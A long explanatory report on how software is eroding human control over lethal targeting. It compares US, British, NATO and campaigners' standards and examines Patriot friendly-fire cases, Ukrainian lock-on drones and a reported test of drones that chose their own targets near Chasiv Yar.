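# Erosion of human control over targeting in Ukraine and in US and NATO operations

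## What human control over targeting means

Targeting is how armed forces find, choose and attack people and objects. Human control over targeting is the principle that a person should decide when to use lethal force and be able to answer for the decision. The United States, Britain and NATO endorse some version of this principle.

Software has made the principle harder to uphold in two places. In Ukraine, the Russian and Ukrainian armies both jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, so engineers have added onboard software that can finish a flight after the link drops and, in some cases, search for a target. US and NATO headquarters use software much earlier in the targeting process, while staff are still sorting intelligence. The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, a map-based program from Palantir that US commands and NATO use to combine intelligence and manage targets.

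A drone that homes in on a tank works very differently from a program that ranks buildings on a screen, but the same questions apply to both: who chose the target, when, with what information, and whether anyone could have stopped the attack.

### The steps of an attack

Western armed forces commonly divide an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. They find a possible target, identify it, decide whether and how to attack, approve the attack, carry it out, and check the result. People and software can both be involved at every step. The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, uses this cycle in a 2026 article about commanders who receive recommendations from AI.

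At the start, an analyst may watch hours of drone video, or a program may scan the footage and flag objects for the analyst to check. If the program does the scanning, the analyst never sees what it did not flag. Identification means deciding whether a blurred shape is, for example, a rocket launcher or a lorry. A careful analyst compares independent sources to decide, while a program produces a label and a confidence score. Mistakes at this stage are serious because everyone at later stages works from the label.

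Deciding means weighing what the attack would achieve against the harm to nearby civilians, and choosing a weapon and a time, often with a lawyer's advice. The next step is human authorisation, in which an identifiable person approves an attack on a particular target. During the strike, a pilot may steer the weapon until impact and be able to divert it at the last second, or may have nothing left to do after launch. Afterwards, somebody studies the footage to work out what the weapon hit. This review is too late to protect the people at the site, but it is how a force discovers that its target labels are wrong.

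Human control over targeting also depends on how much time people have to decide. Staff choose and review deliberate targets before an operation, sometimes over weeks, but they find and attack dynamic targets during it. The Cove describes a scenario in which a commander has ninety seconds to approve an attack on a dynamic target, and the legal officer has thirty of those seconds to review it. An allied country's AI model has produced the recommendation, with a confidence of 0.94. It draws on sixteen hours of work by an allied intelligence cell whose members the commander has never met. People are involved at every step, but it is much less clear what the commander can add in ninety seconds.

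### Who selects and who approves

Most public debate describes human control in terms of a loop. A human "in the loop" must approve each attack before it happens, while a human "on the loop" can stop the machine but it otherwise acts without approval.

American policy uses somewhat different categories, set out in Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023, first issued in 2012). Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". This includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. A weapon with a human on the loop can therefore still count as autonomous, which official reassurances can easily obscure.

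A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Its software may track and identify possible targets, bring them to the operator's attention, rank the selected ones, time the shot and steer the weapon to the target. "Fire and forget" missiles also count as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that make it likely that the missile's seeker will detect only the selected target when it switches on. A specific target group means a particular formation of tanks or flight of aircraft, not a model of tank wherever it appears.

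Lock-on guidance is onboard software that steers a drone through the last part of its flight to a target the pilot has already chosen. A drone with this software is ordinarily semi-autonomous in the American sense. Autonomous target selection is onboard software that searches an area and picks what to strike, with no person approving the choice. A drone that does this is an autonomous weapon, even if it looks identical on the ground to one with lock-on guidance.

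Maven is a decision-support system, which fits neither category. This kind of software finds, ranks or describes possible targets for people, who then decide. The directive excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons, so on its face it does not cover a program that only advises a headquarters. Yet such a program can influence hundreds of attacks, while a single drone carries out one. The distinctive danger of such programs is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

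### The official phrases

Armed forces and their critics have each settled on a form of words for the human part.

The American standard is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon carried the phrase over from the 2012 directive into the 2023 one without defining "appropriate", an omission that both Human Rights Watch (2023) and the Arms Control Association criticized. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) reports that the US mission to the United Nations defended the wording in 2016 as deliberately loose, because the right level of judgment varies with the setting. Other parts of the directive are firmer. A weapon must complete its attack within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions, and must otherwise break off or return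 to the operator for more input. Operators must also have clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) requires "context-appropriate human involvement" for any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets. Either live supervision or limits that someone set on the system beforehand can meet this requirement. The ministry's later policy, *JSP 936*, uses the campaigners' term "meaningful human control" and says it is exercised through that same involvement. In 2024 the UK Government told the UN that it has no fully autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that operate without context-appropriate human involvement or outside human responsibility. That statement would remain true even if British forces had a weapon that picks its own targets within limits set by an officer. Article 36's *New UK Government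 position on “autonomous weapons”*, a response from British campaigners, credited the ministry with conceding that there is a line but criticised it for not describing the line in any detail.

Under NATO's 2021 strategy on artificial intelligence, allies are to use AI with "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and "clear human responsibility shall apply in order to ensure accountability". They are also to be able to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. Responsibility differs from control, however, because an officer can be fully responsible for a weapon without ever having seen its targets.

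Campaigners use "meaningful human control" as their standard, and according to The Cove, 42 states backed it in a joint statement in September 2025. The term has no agreed legal definition, but it ordinarily means that a person must understand, decide on and be able to limit each use of force. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that nobody can meaningfully be held accountable for a weapon without such control. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) accepts "context-appropriate human judgment and control" as equivalent wording, provided that states prohibit systems that inherently lack it.

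The American, British and NATO formulas differ when applied to an actual weapon, although they rest on the same law, which is why The Cove's article calls them siblings. The Israeli Harpy, in service since the early 1990s, is a drone that detects enemy radar emissions, flies at the source and destroys it. The table gives one reading of how each formula would apply if a commander sent such a drone into a set area for a set time and no one approved the particular radar it attacked.

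| Phrase | Who uses it | The radar-hunting drone |
|---|---|---|
| "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | United States | An autonomous weapon, permissible after senior review; the judgment goes into the decision to launch |
| "Context-appropriate human involvement" | Britain | Permissible if the limits on area, time and target are tight enough to count as involvement |
| "Clear human responsibility" | NATO | Permissible if an identifiable person answers for it and operators can deal with misbehaviour |
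| "Meaningful human control" | Campaigners and some states | Doubtful; depends on how well the commander could foresee and limit the particular attack |

### Automatic weapons before 2022

Machines that select targets, such as the Harpy, are not new, so any claim that human control is eroding has to start from what forces already accepted. The Phalanx gun on warships automatically detects incoming missiles and fires at them. In a speech reported by Defense One (2021), Peter Maurer, then president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), said such weapons differ from others in that a person activates them, the environment triggers them, and "the user does not choose the specific target". He added that they existed only in extremely limited circumstances.

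The American directive illustrates those circumstances. It exempts autonomous weapons from its special senior review if an operator supervises them, they engage objects and not people, and they defend a base, a crewed vessel or vehicle, or a deployed drone. For bases and crewed vessels or vehicles, the attack must also be too fast or too large for ordinary handling. The reasoning is clear in the case of a missile diving at a ship, which leaves only seconds for a decision. Hesitation could kill the crew, and there is usually little else in that part of the sky.

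Supervision has failed even there. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot batteries, which defend against aircraft and missiles, shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer and got no reply. According to the British board of inquiry, they had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing both airmen. The board noted that their training had covered generic threats but not how to recognise false alarms. On 2 April the system mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile, and Patriot missiles killed its pilot. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, later found that Patriot's operating procedures were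 largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software.

The Tornado crew died even though a human was in the loop. The machine had already mislabelled their aircraft, and the people who approved the launch accepted that label.

Defenders of autonomy can fairly reply that people also make such errors without computers. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recounts leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers with high-power scopes and a machine-gun team all pointed to the enemy. Ramos gave permission to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos still opposes handing such decisions to machines in close ground combat, where a figure in a window may be preparing to fire or hanging out washing, but thinks autonomy may work in uncluttered places such as open ocean and structured airspace. The Patriot cases happened in structured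 airspace, so they should temper confidence in autonomy there.

The baseline is practice before 2022, when human judgment was imperfect and machines already selected some targets. Forces had mostly limited machine selection to objects, to short engagements around something they were defending, and to weapons under human supervision. The Harpy was an exception because it is an offensive weapon, though it looks for a signal that few civilian objects emit. Erosion means using machine selection more for attack, against people and ordinary vehicles, over larger areas and longer periods, and with less supervision.

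### Four ways control can weaken

**The machine selects the target.** This is the clearest case, but it is harder to distinguish from human selection than the definitions suggest. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a formation of enemy tanks that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. The attack looks semi-autonomous because a person has selected a specific target group. By the time the drones arrive, however, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones now search the area for single tanks that presumably belonged to the formation, software is choosing individual targets from the group a person selected, and it may pick a tank that was never part of that group. The directive does not settle whether the operator has still selected the target in that case.

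**A person approves without enough time or information.** The person still formally approves the target but does not exercise real judgment. The most discussed allegation concerns Israel's Lavender system in Gaza. The Cove summarises reporting in *+972 Magazine*, based on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, and later analysis according to which staff approved the system's recommendations after about twenty seconds. The Israeli military rejected the figures as baseless and described Lavender as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence. Outsiders cannot settle that dispute from public evidence, and the same will be true of most claims of this kind. It would help to know how long the approver had, what the approver could see apart from the machine's own label, and how often approvers refused. A low refusal rate alone proves little, since it could result from either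 good recommendations or inattention.

**Nobody can cancel after launch.** Soldiers have always used weapons they cannot call back, such as artillery shells. How much this matters depends on how much can change between the last human decision and the impact. Just Security notes that early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American attack drone, could pursue a selected target after losing the data link, though operators mostly flew them by hand until the final dive. A few seconds of pursuit without a link is similar to a shell's flight. More can change when a drone searches for an hour with its link jammed. For example, a convoy could leave the area and a school bus could enter it.

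Human control can erode when written rules loosen, because many weapons can already do more than their users allow. The American company Anduril markets its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", and the drone can carry out the whole mission by itself. Yet the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator still makes the final call on each target. If so, human approval depends partly on procedure, and an armed force could remove it without changing the hardware or anything else visible to outsiders. The text of policies is therefore important evidence, which is why a 2026 White House order to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days drew attention.

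These can occur separately. The Patriot crews worked under unchanged rules and approved a launch themselves, but control still failed because they lacked time and good information.

### Control set in advance

There is a serious case against focusing so much on the final moment. The British ministry argues that people can exercise "satisfactory and rigorous human control" without always supervising a system in real time, and that insisting on live supervision may needlessly make a weapon less effective. For example, a ship under attack by hypersonic missiles may have to open fire faster than any human could react. In that case, a person decides beforehand where the system may fire, for how long and at what.

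Critics of autonomous weapons accept a good part of this. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* recommends new rules that would impose much the same limits: restricting weapons to objects that are military by nature, capping the duration, area and scale of their use, and keeping them away from places where civilians are present. The organisation says its proposals are in line with current military practice. But it also wants supervision, with the ability to intervene in time and switch the weapon off, and the ICRC (2026) would ban any autonomous weapon that targets people or whose effects its users cannot sufficiently predict.

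The disagreement is mainly about how much the person setting a weapon's limits can know about what will be inside them. An officer who allows a weapon to attack only active military radars, within ten square kilometres of open sea, for fifteen minutes, has come close to choosing the target. If the officer instead allows it to attack "military vehicles" within ten square kilometres of farmland and villages for three hours, the officer cannot know who will drive through, and the choice of target depends on how well a program can tell an army lorry from a civilian one. Advance limits are a real form of control, and in the first case probably a better one than a tired supervisor with a veto. They provide less control as the area grows, the time lengthens and the target looks more like things that civilians own.

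When officials say in defence of a weapon that a human set its parameters, we can test the claim by checking whether they specify the boundaries, the duration, the target types, and what the weapon does when it finds nothing that matches. Without these details, the claim is hardly more informative than an assurance that a human was in the loop.

### What the law requires

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, places three main duties on an attacker. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, sets them out. The United States has never ratified the protocol but accepts much of its content as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have ratified the treaty.

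Distinction requires attackers to direct attacks only at fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker should expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. Under the rule of precautions, attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, must choose weapons and timing that reduce civilian harm, and must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. States that have joined the protocol must also review the legality of new weapons before using them.

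None of these rules mentions a human in the loop or expressly requires a person to approve each target, but they do require judgments that are hard to make in advance. Whether harm is "excessive" depends on who is near the target and the military value of destroying it at the time. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) therefore treats context-specific human assessments as an existing legal requirement. The duty to cancel an attack is also hard to apply, because it arises once a problem "becomes apparent", and nothing can become apparent to anyone if no one is watching. A military lawyer could answer that the law requires only what is feasible, and that gunners cannot recall shells either. That argument is sound for a weapon in its last few seconds of flight, but much weaker if a force chose to send a target-seeking weapon with no communications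 link when it had another that someone could have watched.

No treaty specific to autonomous weapons is in force. Russia and the United States have argued that existing law is enough, according to a Reuters report that ThePrint carried in March 2026. A group of government experts under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has drafted possible rules. Its *Rolling Text* (2025) would restate the three duties for autonomous weapons and add a requirement of "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In November 2026 the convention's members failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty, as JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported. The experts are due to continue drafting through 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether the rules will be binding.

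## Ukrainian drones that finish an attack on a target a pilot chose

While those talks continue, drones with lock-on guidance fly in combat in Ukraine every day. Many are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which are small, cheap aircraft that carry explosives. A pilot steers the drone using live video from its camera until lock-on guidance takes over for the last stretch of the flight. After that, the pilot may no longer be able to turn the drone away.

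### Why jamming led to onboard guidance

A jammer transmits noise on the radio frequencies that carry the pilot's commands and the drone's video. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in 2025 by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes Russian units using large jammers to disrupt links over wide areas and portable ones to protect a valuable vehicle or position within roughly 200 to 300 metres. The portable ones break the link during the final approach, when the pilot most needs it. Hills and buildings can also block the signal, and even over a working link, delays of two to three seconds make a moving car hard to hit.

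Front-line operators told CSIS that missions with small, cheap FPV drones usually succeeded only 10 to 15 percent of the time, and that even very skilled pilots reached only 30 to 50 percent. CSIS put the rate with onboard guidance at around 70 to 80 percent, which meant one or two drones could do what had taken eight or nine. CSIS drew on interviews with officers and manufacturers. Some soldiers who spoke to journalists that year were much less impressed with the guidance.

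Ukrainian developers had begun working by mid-2023 on software that keeps a drone locked on to its target if the link to the pilot breaks, according to Trench Art, a newsletter that covers the war. Russia's Lancet-3 attack drone got similar software in the second half of that year, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). Early videos were not clear proof of this ability. TWZ's *Automated terminal attack capability appears to be making its way into Ukraine's FPV drones* pointed out that the drones in two celebrated clips might just have held their course after the link broke. Without lock-on guidance to follow the target, a drone that holds its course will miss a vehicle that turns. The Christian Science Monitor's *Ukraine’s AI drones are now actively deployed in combat* reported that by November 2024 Ukraine had dozens of AI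 systems in use, though only on a small share of its drones.

Both armies also had a simpler answer to jamming, a drone that trails a fibre-optic cable through which the pilot can see and steer. Russia began fielding these in 2024. In Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia*, published in September 2025, Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chairman of Ukraine's Artificial Intelligence Committee, called fibre-optic drones far more effective than AI targeting. Cables have drawbacks, so an army may have good reasons to prefer lock-on guidance, but it does not always have to take the pilot out of the last stretch of flight to overcome jamming.

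### How the pilot and the software divide the work

The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes an attack on abandoned warehouses at Borysivka, an occupied village by the Russian border. A surveillance drone had spotted signs that a Russian drone team had moved into them, and jamming had defeated two attempts to hit them with ordinary drones. A pilot called Lipa made the third attempt with a Bumblebee, a drone from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Lipa's navigator, Bober, checked the camera image and a digital map and agreed that they had found the right building. Lipa then flipped a switch, and the drone dived by itself. It lost contact on the way down but still hit the wall. It was unclear whether the explosion harmed any soldiers.

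Two people identified this target from live images and a map, and one of them authorised the attack by flipping the switch. Neither could have stopped the attack after the link dropped.

CSIS describes the same sequence for VGI-9, which manufacturers called one of the most widely used guidance systems. The pilot flies the drone to the area, searches for a target, confirms it by eye and activates the lock. The software then tracks the chosen point and steers towards it. If the link holds, the pilot can still nudge the drone, for example towards the thinnest armour on a tank.

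Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist whose comments prm.ua reported, separates three functions that people often confuse: recognising a target, selecting it and guiding the drone to it. Software can recognise the target and guide the drone while a person makes the selection. Video of a strike often doesn't show which of these functions software performed. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* describes clips of the Hornet, another drone from Schmidt's venture, in which a red square appears around a Russian lorry and the drone then dives at it. The square would look the same whether a pilot or a program had chosen the lorry.

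### What seemed possible in 2025

CSIS judged that autonomy, meaning a machine's ability to accomplish a mission in complex conditions with little supervision, was not yet present on the battlefield. People still made the decisions to attack. Onboard software could recognise targets from about one kilometre away in combat and up to two kilometres in ideal conditions. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, equal to about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones it built that year.

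The Institute for the Study of War, another Washington think tank, was more sceptical, finding in June 2025 that neither army was using AI drones at scale. It cited a Ukrainian manufacturer who called the technology "raw". He said it had difficulty following moving targets and that FPV cameras could not recognise a target 500 metres away. Soldiers who spoke to Euromaidan Press that year described similar problems. One pilot said the software worked badly when the target was a vehicle on uneven ground. Heorhii Volkov, who commands a drone unit in the Khartiia Brigade of Ukraine's National Guard, found it most useful when the target was already on fire and easy to see. Many units had lost interest in 2024, after a company sold cheap guidance kits that performed poorly and came without training.

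Even then, products differed a great deal. The Times reported that a guidance module from NORDA Dynamics, a Ukrainian company, could at first lock on from 400 metres, and from 2,000 metres by the summer of 2025. A Times reporter watched a test pilot repeatedly lock an unarmed drone onto a moving car, whose driver could not shake it off. By the end of the year NORDA had supplied more than 50,000 modules to front-line units, five times the number of AI-enhanced drones in the 2024 purchase. The delivery figure does not show how many modules were used in strikes, and the Times noted that drones under full human control remained far more common and caused most battlefield wounds.

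The 2025 assessments are therefore out of date on scale, and probably on moving targets too. In 2026 Trench Art reported that the widespread adoption of AI guidance had largely solved the jamming problem that had disillusioned one foreign volunteer in a Ukrainian drone team. The assessments remain more accurate on whether machines run whole missions. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, published in April 2026, draws on interviews with more than a dozen developers, soldiers and analysts. One programmer with the National Guard called the current stage "task-level autonomy", meaning that software handles tracking, navigation or the final approach but does not reliably combine them with the search for a target and the decision to attack. Ukraine has since tested drones that choose their own targets.

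### The ministry's test and its figures

The best official evidence on performance is a 2026 trial that Ukraine's defence ministry ran with Brave1, the government's defence-technology cluster. The ministry's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* describes the trial. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, find a moving, lightly armoured vehicle and lock onto it from at least 500 metres away. The pilot then let go of the controls, and the drone had to hit the vehicle by itself. Each company had up to three attempts and needed two hits to pass. Six of the seven companies passed, and the ministry recommended their products for procurement.

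This was a real advance on what the manufacturer had described in May 2025, but the test set a modest standard. A system that hits half the time has an even chance of getting at least two hits in three attempts, and one that hits three times out of four will pass about 84 percent of the time. Six passes from seven firms is therefore roughly what one would expect from systems that hit three-quarters of their targets, which is close to the success rate CSIS had reported.

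The trial measured hits rather than the pilot's control over the drone. It offers some evidence on whether a drone can reach a moving vehicle. The ministry's account mentions no jamming, no other vehicles near the target and no order to break off an attack. The account therefore offers no evidence on whether the drone would stay with the right vehicle in traffic or whether a pilot could call it back.

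In the same announcement, the ministry said that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year. It gave no base figure and did not say what share of all drone strikes these were or what the drones hit. Some may have been hits on other drones. Varenikova (2026) reported in June that Ukrainian interceptors had made dozens of AI-assisted strikes since November on Shahed-type drones, the long-range drones that Russia sends against Ukrainian cities. Shooting down an unmanned aircraft raises far fewer questions about human control than attacking a lorry. The ministry's claim is good evidence that use is growing quickly, but it does not help much in estimating how many people now face such weapons.

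A second announcement, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons*, said that Ukrainian units used more than 70 different AI and computer-vision systems to strike targets. That figure is the number of products, so it doesn't show how many drones use them. The ministry's goal is to have computer vision and AI on every front-line drone. Some of that software will only navigate, so meeting the goal would not put lock-on guidance on every drone, but the ministry is almost certainly moving toward wider use of it.

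According to both announcements, a person still decides to strike, and *Smart weapons* specifies that an operator makes the final decision on "target selection and engagement". Lock-on guidance as pilots describe it fits that statement. But the ministry does not say when the operator must decide, what the operator must have seen, or how anyone checks. The statement therefore covers both a pilot who studies a tank from 300 metres and one who accepts a blurred shape at two kilometres because the software has drawn a box around it.

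### When the software finds the target first

At Borysivka, people identified the building before the software took over, but software can also detect a target before the pilot does. *Found it, hit it* (Kuzakov and Martyshchenko, 2026), an October front-line report for Radio Svoboda, the Ukrainian service of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, quotes an enthusiastic description of software that detects a target a kilometre away and puts a little square on it when the pilot may not see it. Bumblebee pilots told the Times that their software draws green squares around foot soldiers, bunkers and vehicles, often before the pilot has noticed them.

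The square can improve a pilot's decision by drawing attention to an object, such as a camouflaged gun, that the pilot might otherwise miss in a poor picture. If the pilot then flies closer and identifies the object by eye before locking on, the approval is as good as it would have been without the software. But a pilot who cannot see the target has no way to check the software's label, so approving the attack means accepting that label, as the Patriot crew did in 2003. It is unclear from published accounts how often pilots wait for a clear view.

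The headline of the Radio Svoboda report goes further than the quotation and says that drones now find and hit targets "without an operator". Members of the Khartiia Brigade have said that the Bumblebee can work with or without a pilot, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026). Both phrases could mean that nobody chose the target, or only that nobody steered the drone after a person chose it. At the end of 2025 the Times reported that a Bumblebee still needed a person to designate its target.

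A pilot's trust in the square should depend on how often it is wrong. The ministry says that Avengers, an AI system that scans battlefield video, detects 70 percent of the enemy equipment visible in it, in 2.2 seconds each. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press in 2026 that AI-assisted drones regularly failed to detect targets that sharp-eyed pilots could see. These misses mostly mean lost opportunities for Ukraine. False alarms are more dangerous to bystanders, and the ministry published no rate for them. Volkov said in 2025 that trees confused the software and that it could mistake a shiny puddle for a vehicle.

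One company told CSIS that its software could tell infantry, civilian cars, minivans, lorries and tanks apart. Even a correct label gives only the kind of object, and may leave out the most important facts. For example, a lorry on a road in occupied Ukraine may be carrying shells or vegetables, and an infantryman may be trying to surrender. The pilot has to work that out from the video or from intelligence about the road.

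Lock-on guidance also lets people with little training fly attack drones. CSIS found that soldiers could learn to use such drones in half an hour to a day, while ordinary FPV flying takes long practice. A Khartiia pilot told the Times that the Bumblebee had at first needed a professional and "now it can fly with a newbie". CSIS argued, plausibly, that operators who no longer struggle with the controls can concentrate on larger decisions. But learning to recognise what is on the screen takes longer than learning to operate the drone, so easier flying also means that people with less experience of viewing a battlefield from the air can authorise attacks.

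Speed may add to the pressure. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект змінює сучасну війну та прискорює роботу дронів* (2026), summarising a Financial Times report, says that going from detection to a possible attack could take about 20 minutes early in the war, and that some stages now take less than two minutes or even seconds. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first covers the whole process and the second only some stages. The time saved may also come from flying or passing messages, leaving the pilot as much time to think as before.

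### How long the approval has to remain valid

After the lock, the attack relies on the pilot's earlier judgment. How old that judgment is at impact depends on the distance to the target and the drone's speed. The Times gives a top speed of about 70 miles (113 kilometres) an hour for small multicopters. The table uses that speed, so its times are minimums for a drone flying straight to a point. The last column shows how far a lorry doing 40 kilometres an hour would travel in that time.

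| Lock-on distance | Where the figure comes from | Time to impact | Lorry's movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 m | NORDA's early modules | 13 seconds | 140 m |
| 500 m | Minimum in the ministry's test | 16 seconds | 180 m |
| 1,000 m | Average recognition range in combat, according to CSIS | 32 seconds | 350 m |
| 2,000 m | NORDA's module in summer 2025 | 64 seconds | 710 m |

A lorry driving away from the drone would stretch the last figure to more than a minute and a half.

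The comparison with an artillery shell in flight works well for a bunker or a parked howitzer, but less well for a vehicle. A shell lands at the place the gunner chose, whereas a locked drone follows the vehicle. This makes the drone better at hitting the approved target, but it may do so in surroundings the pilot never assessed. A pilot may lock onto an army lorry on an empty road, and a minute later the lorry may be passing a bus stop. The lorry is still a lawful target, but nobody has weighed the harm to the people at the stop.

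At 400 metres this is a small worry, since a pilot can usually foresee most of what will happen in the next 13 seconds. At two kilometres it does weaken the authorisation, at least where civilians live. Distance matters much less on a stretch of front that civilians have left.

### Whether the pilot can call it off

The software lets the pilot intervene while the radio link lasts. In the test that the Times watched, the NORDA pilot more than once let the drone dive almost to the car's windscreen, then took back control and turned away. If the link is lost, the pilot can no longer abort the attack, because the command travels over the same connection. Pavlov and Hunder (2025), in *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, report that the drones can keep flying at the target after the pilot loses contact. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine presents this as an advantage of the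 technology, and it is the main reason for having it. An army could program its drones to break off when the signal fails, but a jammer would then defeat them as easily as before.

Pilots can therefore reliably abort an attack unless the signal is being jammed, in which case they may be unable to. The New York Times, Reuters and the ministry all describe strikes that continue after the signal is lost, but the ministry has not published the number of such strikes.

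Defenders of lock-on guidance can answer that the older method offered less control than it seems to. A pilot whose picture arrives two or three seconds late has little chance of reacting to a child who runs into the road. When jammers cut the link to an ordinary FPV drone, it crashes with its explosives wherever it is. A drone that continues to the target a pilot identified may well be safer than an ordinary one.

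This answer is strongest when the pilot locks on late. A portable jammer reaches only 200 to 300 metres, so a pilot facing one could in principle keep control until about ten seconds before impact. Wide-area jamming forces the pilot to hand over control earlier, and a pilot may also do so out of caution. The ministry's requirement of at least 500 metres sets no maximum distance. That makes sense as a test of performance, but a limit on how far away a pilot may lock on when civilians could be nearby would be more useful for human control.

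### When the tracker moves to another object

A drone's tracker sometimes fails to keep it on the target the pilot marked. The Institute for the Study of War cites footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 locked onto an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. One old video cannot establish how often this happens, and newer software is probably better, but it shows that a drone can strike something nobody authorised even when the pilot's authorisation was sound. The pilot might notice and take over if the link is working, but otherwise the unit may learn of the mistake only if another drone is filming.

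The public tests provide little evidence about this risk. The NORDA drone chased one car through open fields in daylight, with no traffic or parked vehicles, and the ministry describes a single armoured vehicle. Lyuba Shipovich, who heads Dignitas, an organisation that trains and equips Ukrainian drone units, said in 2025 that the units generally avoided AI targeting at the front line and got the best results 40 to 120 kilometres from it, against fixed targets such as radars. One reason they avoided it at the front was the danger of hitting their own side. Soldiers have a strong interest in avoiding mistakes near their comrades, but it is unclear whether they take the same care where the only bystanders are civilians behind Russian lines.

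Guidance software can also blur the line between tracking a target and choosing one when it is working properly. A Ukrainian pilot called Mex told Reuters about a strike 20 kilometres away on what appeared to be a Russian tank, which Mex said would have been impossible without the software. Mex said the guidance system has a memory of cars, motorcycles and other objects, so a pilot can set a point two or three kilometres short of a car and the system "will already adjust to it". With a lone car on an empty road, the software only corrects the pilot's aim, but if two cars are close together, it may determine which one the drone hits.

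## Ukrainian tests of drones that choose their own targets

On 10 June 2026, New Scientist reported a test in which a Ukrainian team is said to have sent ten drones to search a stretch of the front. Software picked the targets, and the team reportedly saw nothing of the attack until it was over, whereas a pilot who sends a drone towards two cars on a road has at least seen the cars. The drone-maker who described the test said the attack killed Russian soldiers.

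### The test near Chasiv Yar

The drone-maker is Alexander Kokhanovskyy. Smith's *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update* describes him as a professional gamer and wealthy games entrepreneur who now works with a drone startup. He spoke to New Scientist at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy.

dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians* (2026) gives the fullest description of the flight. The quadcopters flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes, to an area near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in eastern Ukraine. They then switched to what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator mode", in which an AI model searched the area for targets. They had no control link and sent back no video, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said. Pilots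 later flew ordinary drones over the area and concluded that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

If this is accurate, the drones were autonomous weapons under the American definition. People chose the area and the moment of launch, but not the soldiers or the truck. The last human decision came about ten minutes before the search began, whereas a drone that locks on from two kilometres away hits its target about a minute later. Limiting the search to a set area gave civilians some protection, because most had left that part of the front. It did not protect soldiers who were wounded or trying to surrender, whom the law also forbids attacking.

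Roman Svitan, a Ukrainian flight instructor and military commentator, described the software differently in Komersant Ukrainian's *Ukrainian AI-powered drones are already selecting their own targets*. He said "Terminator" is a mode that switches on when the drone loses contact with its operator, well beyond Ukrainian positions. That would make it a backup for piloted flight, and software would start choosing targets when Russian jamming cut the link. Kokhanovskyy described drones programmed before launch to search on their own, which commanders can plan for more easily because they at least know when and where the search will start.

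### How far to believe the account

The articles about this test all go back to Kokhanovskyy's statements, so their number does not strengthen the evidence. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* (August 2026) called these statements the only evidence that soldiers had died in such an attack. Kyiv has not confirmed the test and probably won't, according to Gerald Mako, a researcher on military AI, in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). None of these accounts names the unit that took part or the officer who approved the launch.

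Kokhanovskyy also stands to gain from the story. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that he wants Ukraine to change its rules on autonomous targeting and is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones, which for now need a person only at the last step. A story about drones that worked without a pilot helps advertise that product. But it could also embarrass the government whose permission he needs, and he told it at an embassy event, where officials said the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies. No account of the event mentions officials denying his story.

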